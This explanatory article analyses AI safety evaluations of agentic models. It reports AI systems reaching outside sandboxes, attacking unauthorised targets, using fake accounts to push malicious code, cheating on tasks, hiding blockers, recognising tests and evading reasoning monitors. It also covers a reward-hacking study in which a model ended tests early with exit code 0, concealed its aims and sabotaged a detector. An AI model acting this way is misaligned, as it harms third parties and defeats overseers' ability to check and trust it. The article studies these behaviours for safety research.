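Developers' own tests mostly show large improvements. Anthropic tests its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes (isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach). Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3 per cent.

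*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) probably describes the same test. Each scenario gives the model a routine task and places something that would help with it outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models still reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave there far less often than earlier models. If the 3.1 per cent comes from this test, Mythos 5.2 misused what it found in about a tenth to a sixth of the cases where it reached outside.

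That would mean the improvement came mainly from what the models chose to do, rather than from failing to find a way out. The distinction matters because a weak model that doesn't know how to leave a sandbox can look well behaved. In some cases, the models may also have reached outside the sandbox because they misunderstood the rules. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, reduced the behaviour by up to 96 per cent.

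OpenAI built a similar test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model difficult or impossible tasks and checks whether it goes beyond the targets it is allowed to attack. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for public use, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and its successor in none, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

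An older result fits the same pattern. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives rates of hacking under a prompt that prohibits it, on tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen.

| Test | Earlier model (%) | Later model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking in computer use, despite a prompt against it | Claude Opus 4.6: 31.6 | Claude Mythos Preview: 3.8 |
| Using credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox | Claude Mythos 5: 39 | Claude Mythos 5.2: 3.1 |
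| Going beyond authorised targets | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48 | GPT-6 Astra: 0 |

The rows can't be read as one trend because each comes from a different test. Mythos 5 came after Mythos Preview and still had a high rate in the sandbox test. It also caused real harm in another exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and in 9 of 43 runs took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

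Nine in 43 is 21 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 11 to 35. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so this isn't an estimate for ordinary use. For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found misbehaviour such as working with checks disabled in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions it monitored. Tests designed to tempt a model give much higher rates than everyday work, and they may also exaggerate the improvement between releases. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the technology site Sify. That improvement is much smaller than a fall from 48 per cent to zero.

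OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models show why one measure of misconduct isn't enough. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, which OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls "blocker deception". Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, which suggests that the models can report obstacles but don't always do so unprompted.

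None of these comparisons isolates capability, because the developers changed other parts of post-training too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* says the company used new safety training for GPT-6 Astra and strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions. The falling rates therefore show that a developer can release a more capable agent that misbehaves less in the developer's tests, but not what would have happened if the developer had trained only for capability.

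### Twenty models on the same test

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares agents from different developers. Its cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. A run counts as cheating if, for example, the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it shouldn't. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private, so developers can't train on them.

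The table shows 8 of the 20 models. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
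| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The small differences among the lowest scores may mean little. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent. If it cheated in only a fifth of those runs, it would score 0.8 per cent. The whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models could therefore come from one scenario. The high scores can't come from one scenario, because Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 of the 25, and Grok 4.7 in at least 13.

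The developer clearly seems to matter. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models that cheated least. Even if the two companies had supplied 12 of the 20 models, the chance of their taking all seven places at random would be only about 1 in 100. (The real evidence is somewhat weaker than this, because models from one company aren't independent of one another.)

But the developer can't be the whole explanation, because Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. Both Gemini 4 models cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer generation is probably more capable, so it can finish more tasks without needing to cheat. But Google may also have changed its safety training or fixed faulty rewards between the two generations, and we can't tell from the scores which of these reduced the cheating.

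Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst. The best open models are generally some months behind the best closed ones, so a line fitted to all 20 models would probably show cheating falling as capability rises. That trend would have the same pooling problem, because the companies with the most capable models may also work hardest to prevent cheating, and the ranking can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of that work. The ranking is evidence against the claim that more capable agents must cheat more, since some of the most capable models available cheated least.

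A developer's place in such a ranking can also change quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised targets in almost half of OpenAI's test cases, and within months OpenAI had the lowest rate of cheating on Gray Swan's test. The tests are different, but the results suggest that good conduct by agents, like cooperation in games, is not a fixed trait of a company.

### When a model recognises the test

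A model may behave better in a test because it recognises the test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a system's ability to recognise when someone is testing it. Signs of this awareness may appear in the model's output or chain of thought, or only in its internal states.

Suppose a model recognises the test in a share $a$ of runs. If it misbehaves at rate $m_1$ when it recognises the test and $m_0$ when it doesn't, the measured rate is

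$$m_{\text{test}} = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0.$$

The rate of misconduct in real work should be close to $m_0$, because the model seldom has reason to suspect a test there. For example, a hypothetical model might never misbehave when it recognises a test, but misbehave 40 per cent of the time otherwise. If it recognises 20 per cent of tests, its measured rate is 32 per cent. If its successor recognises 90 per cent and is otherwise the same, the measured rate drops to 4 per cent, although users would see no improvement.

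Models seem to be getting more aware of when they are being evaluated. In Anthropic's automated audit, 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold for evaluation awareness, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The threshold is fairly strict, because an investigator examines the model's internal states and a judge must find that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice.

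The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports a much higher figure from one of the institute's own tests, in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Considering this possibility is weaker than believing it. But if suspicion were enough to prevent misconduct, the measured rate of misconduct in that test could not exceed 4 per cent, even if the model always misbehaved when it suspected nothing.

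Awareness would need to have a very strong effect to account for the whole fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent in Anthropic's weakened sandbox. If both models had the same $m_0$ and never misbehaved when they recognised a test, Mythos 5.2 would have to recognise at least 92 per cent of the scenarios. The audit's figure was 43 per cent and the UK test's was 96 per cent, but neither comes from the sandbox scenarios, so it is still unclear whether awareness alone explains the fall.

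XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being tested. cheema objects that Anthropic measures how often test awareness occurs but says little about whether it makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

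OpenAI's results are open to the same doubt. GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it might be in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, according to the newsletter Transformer. Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model is aligned. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises a similar objection to one of OpenAI's main tests, which gave the model hard hacking problems and hid a second, forbidden solution in the software that ran the evaluation. A model that recognises the forbidden solution as a test can avoid it without being any more trustworthy elsewhere. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness of being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*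 (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Awareness of being tested could also raise the measured rate of misconduct, because a model that thinks a network is simulated may take risks it would avoid if it believed real people were on the other end. Researchers could test this directly by running the same scenarios twice, once normally and once while suppressing the model's internal signal that it is being tested. The difference between the two rates would be an estimate of how much the model's good conduct depends on that signal, provided that suppressing it doesn't disturb anything else.

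### Reward hacking and its spread

Training can teach a model to cheat. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, and it can happen in RLVR whenever the checking program has a flaw. For example, a coding task may count as solved if the test program ends with exit code 0, the usual signal for success. A model can write a line that ends the program with that code before any test runs. The checker then gives the full reward for code that doesn't work, and training makes the model more likely to use the trick again.

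*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) reports an experiment on whether such a habit spreads. The researchers, from Anthropic, gave a pretrained model knowledge of several tricks, either by training it further on invented documents that described them or by mentioning them in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where the tricks would work.

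The model learned to use the tricks, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on every measure of wider misconduct, though nobody had trained it for this. When the researchers asked about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about hiding its real aims behind a friendly answer. When they asked it to help write a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. The detector it produced was 65 per cent as effective as one from a baseline model.

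Ordinary safety training fixed only part of this. After RLHF on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the problem was gone.

Three measures did work. One was to stop the model from learning the tricks, for instance by penalising them. Another was to use more varied safety training, including situations beyond ordinary chat. The third was "inoculation prompting", which means telling the model during training that using the tricks is acceptable. A one-line change of this kind to the prompt reduced the wider misconduct by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still hacked more than 99 per cent of the time.

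The researchers' explanation is that a model learns something about itself from the behavior that training rewards. Text on the web links cheating with other bad conduct, so a model rewarded for breaking the rules may come to act like a rule-breaker in general. If the prompt permits a hack, using it no longer breaks a rule. The inoculation result fits this explanation well, because the prompt gave the model permission to hack but barely changed how much it hacked.

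Unlike the release figures, this is causal evidence. The researchers knew the starting model, chose the training and tested the model throughout, so differences between companies or product generations can't explain the result. The variants are even more informative, because a one-line difference in the training prompt determined whether the model misbehaved widely or mostly didn't. When Mythos 5.2 does better than Mythos 5, by contrast, outsiders can't tell which of many changes was responsible.

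However, the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning with sound rewards makes models misbehave. The damage came from rewarding a model for cheating, and it largely disappeared when the researchers prevented the cheating. The set-up also made cheating unusually likely, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks would work. How often the same thing happens in ordinary training depends on how many faulty checkers a developer leaves in place and how soon the developer notices them.

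InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to commit more serious misconduct. Good conduct can also spread. When Jagadeesh and colleagues gave their model extra training on conversations about health, it cheated less on impossible coding tasks. More capable models may find more flaws in a checker, leaving developers more to repair as capability training continues.
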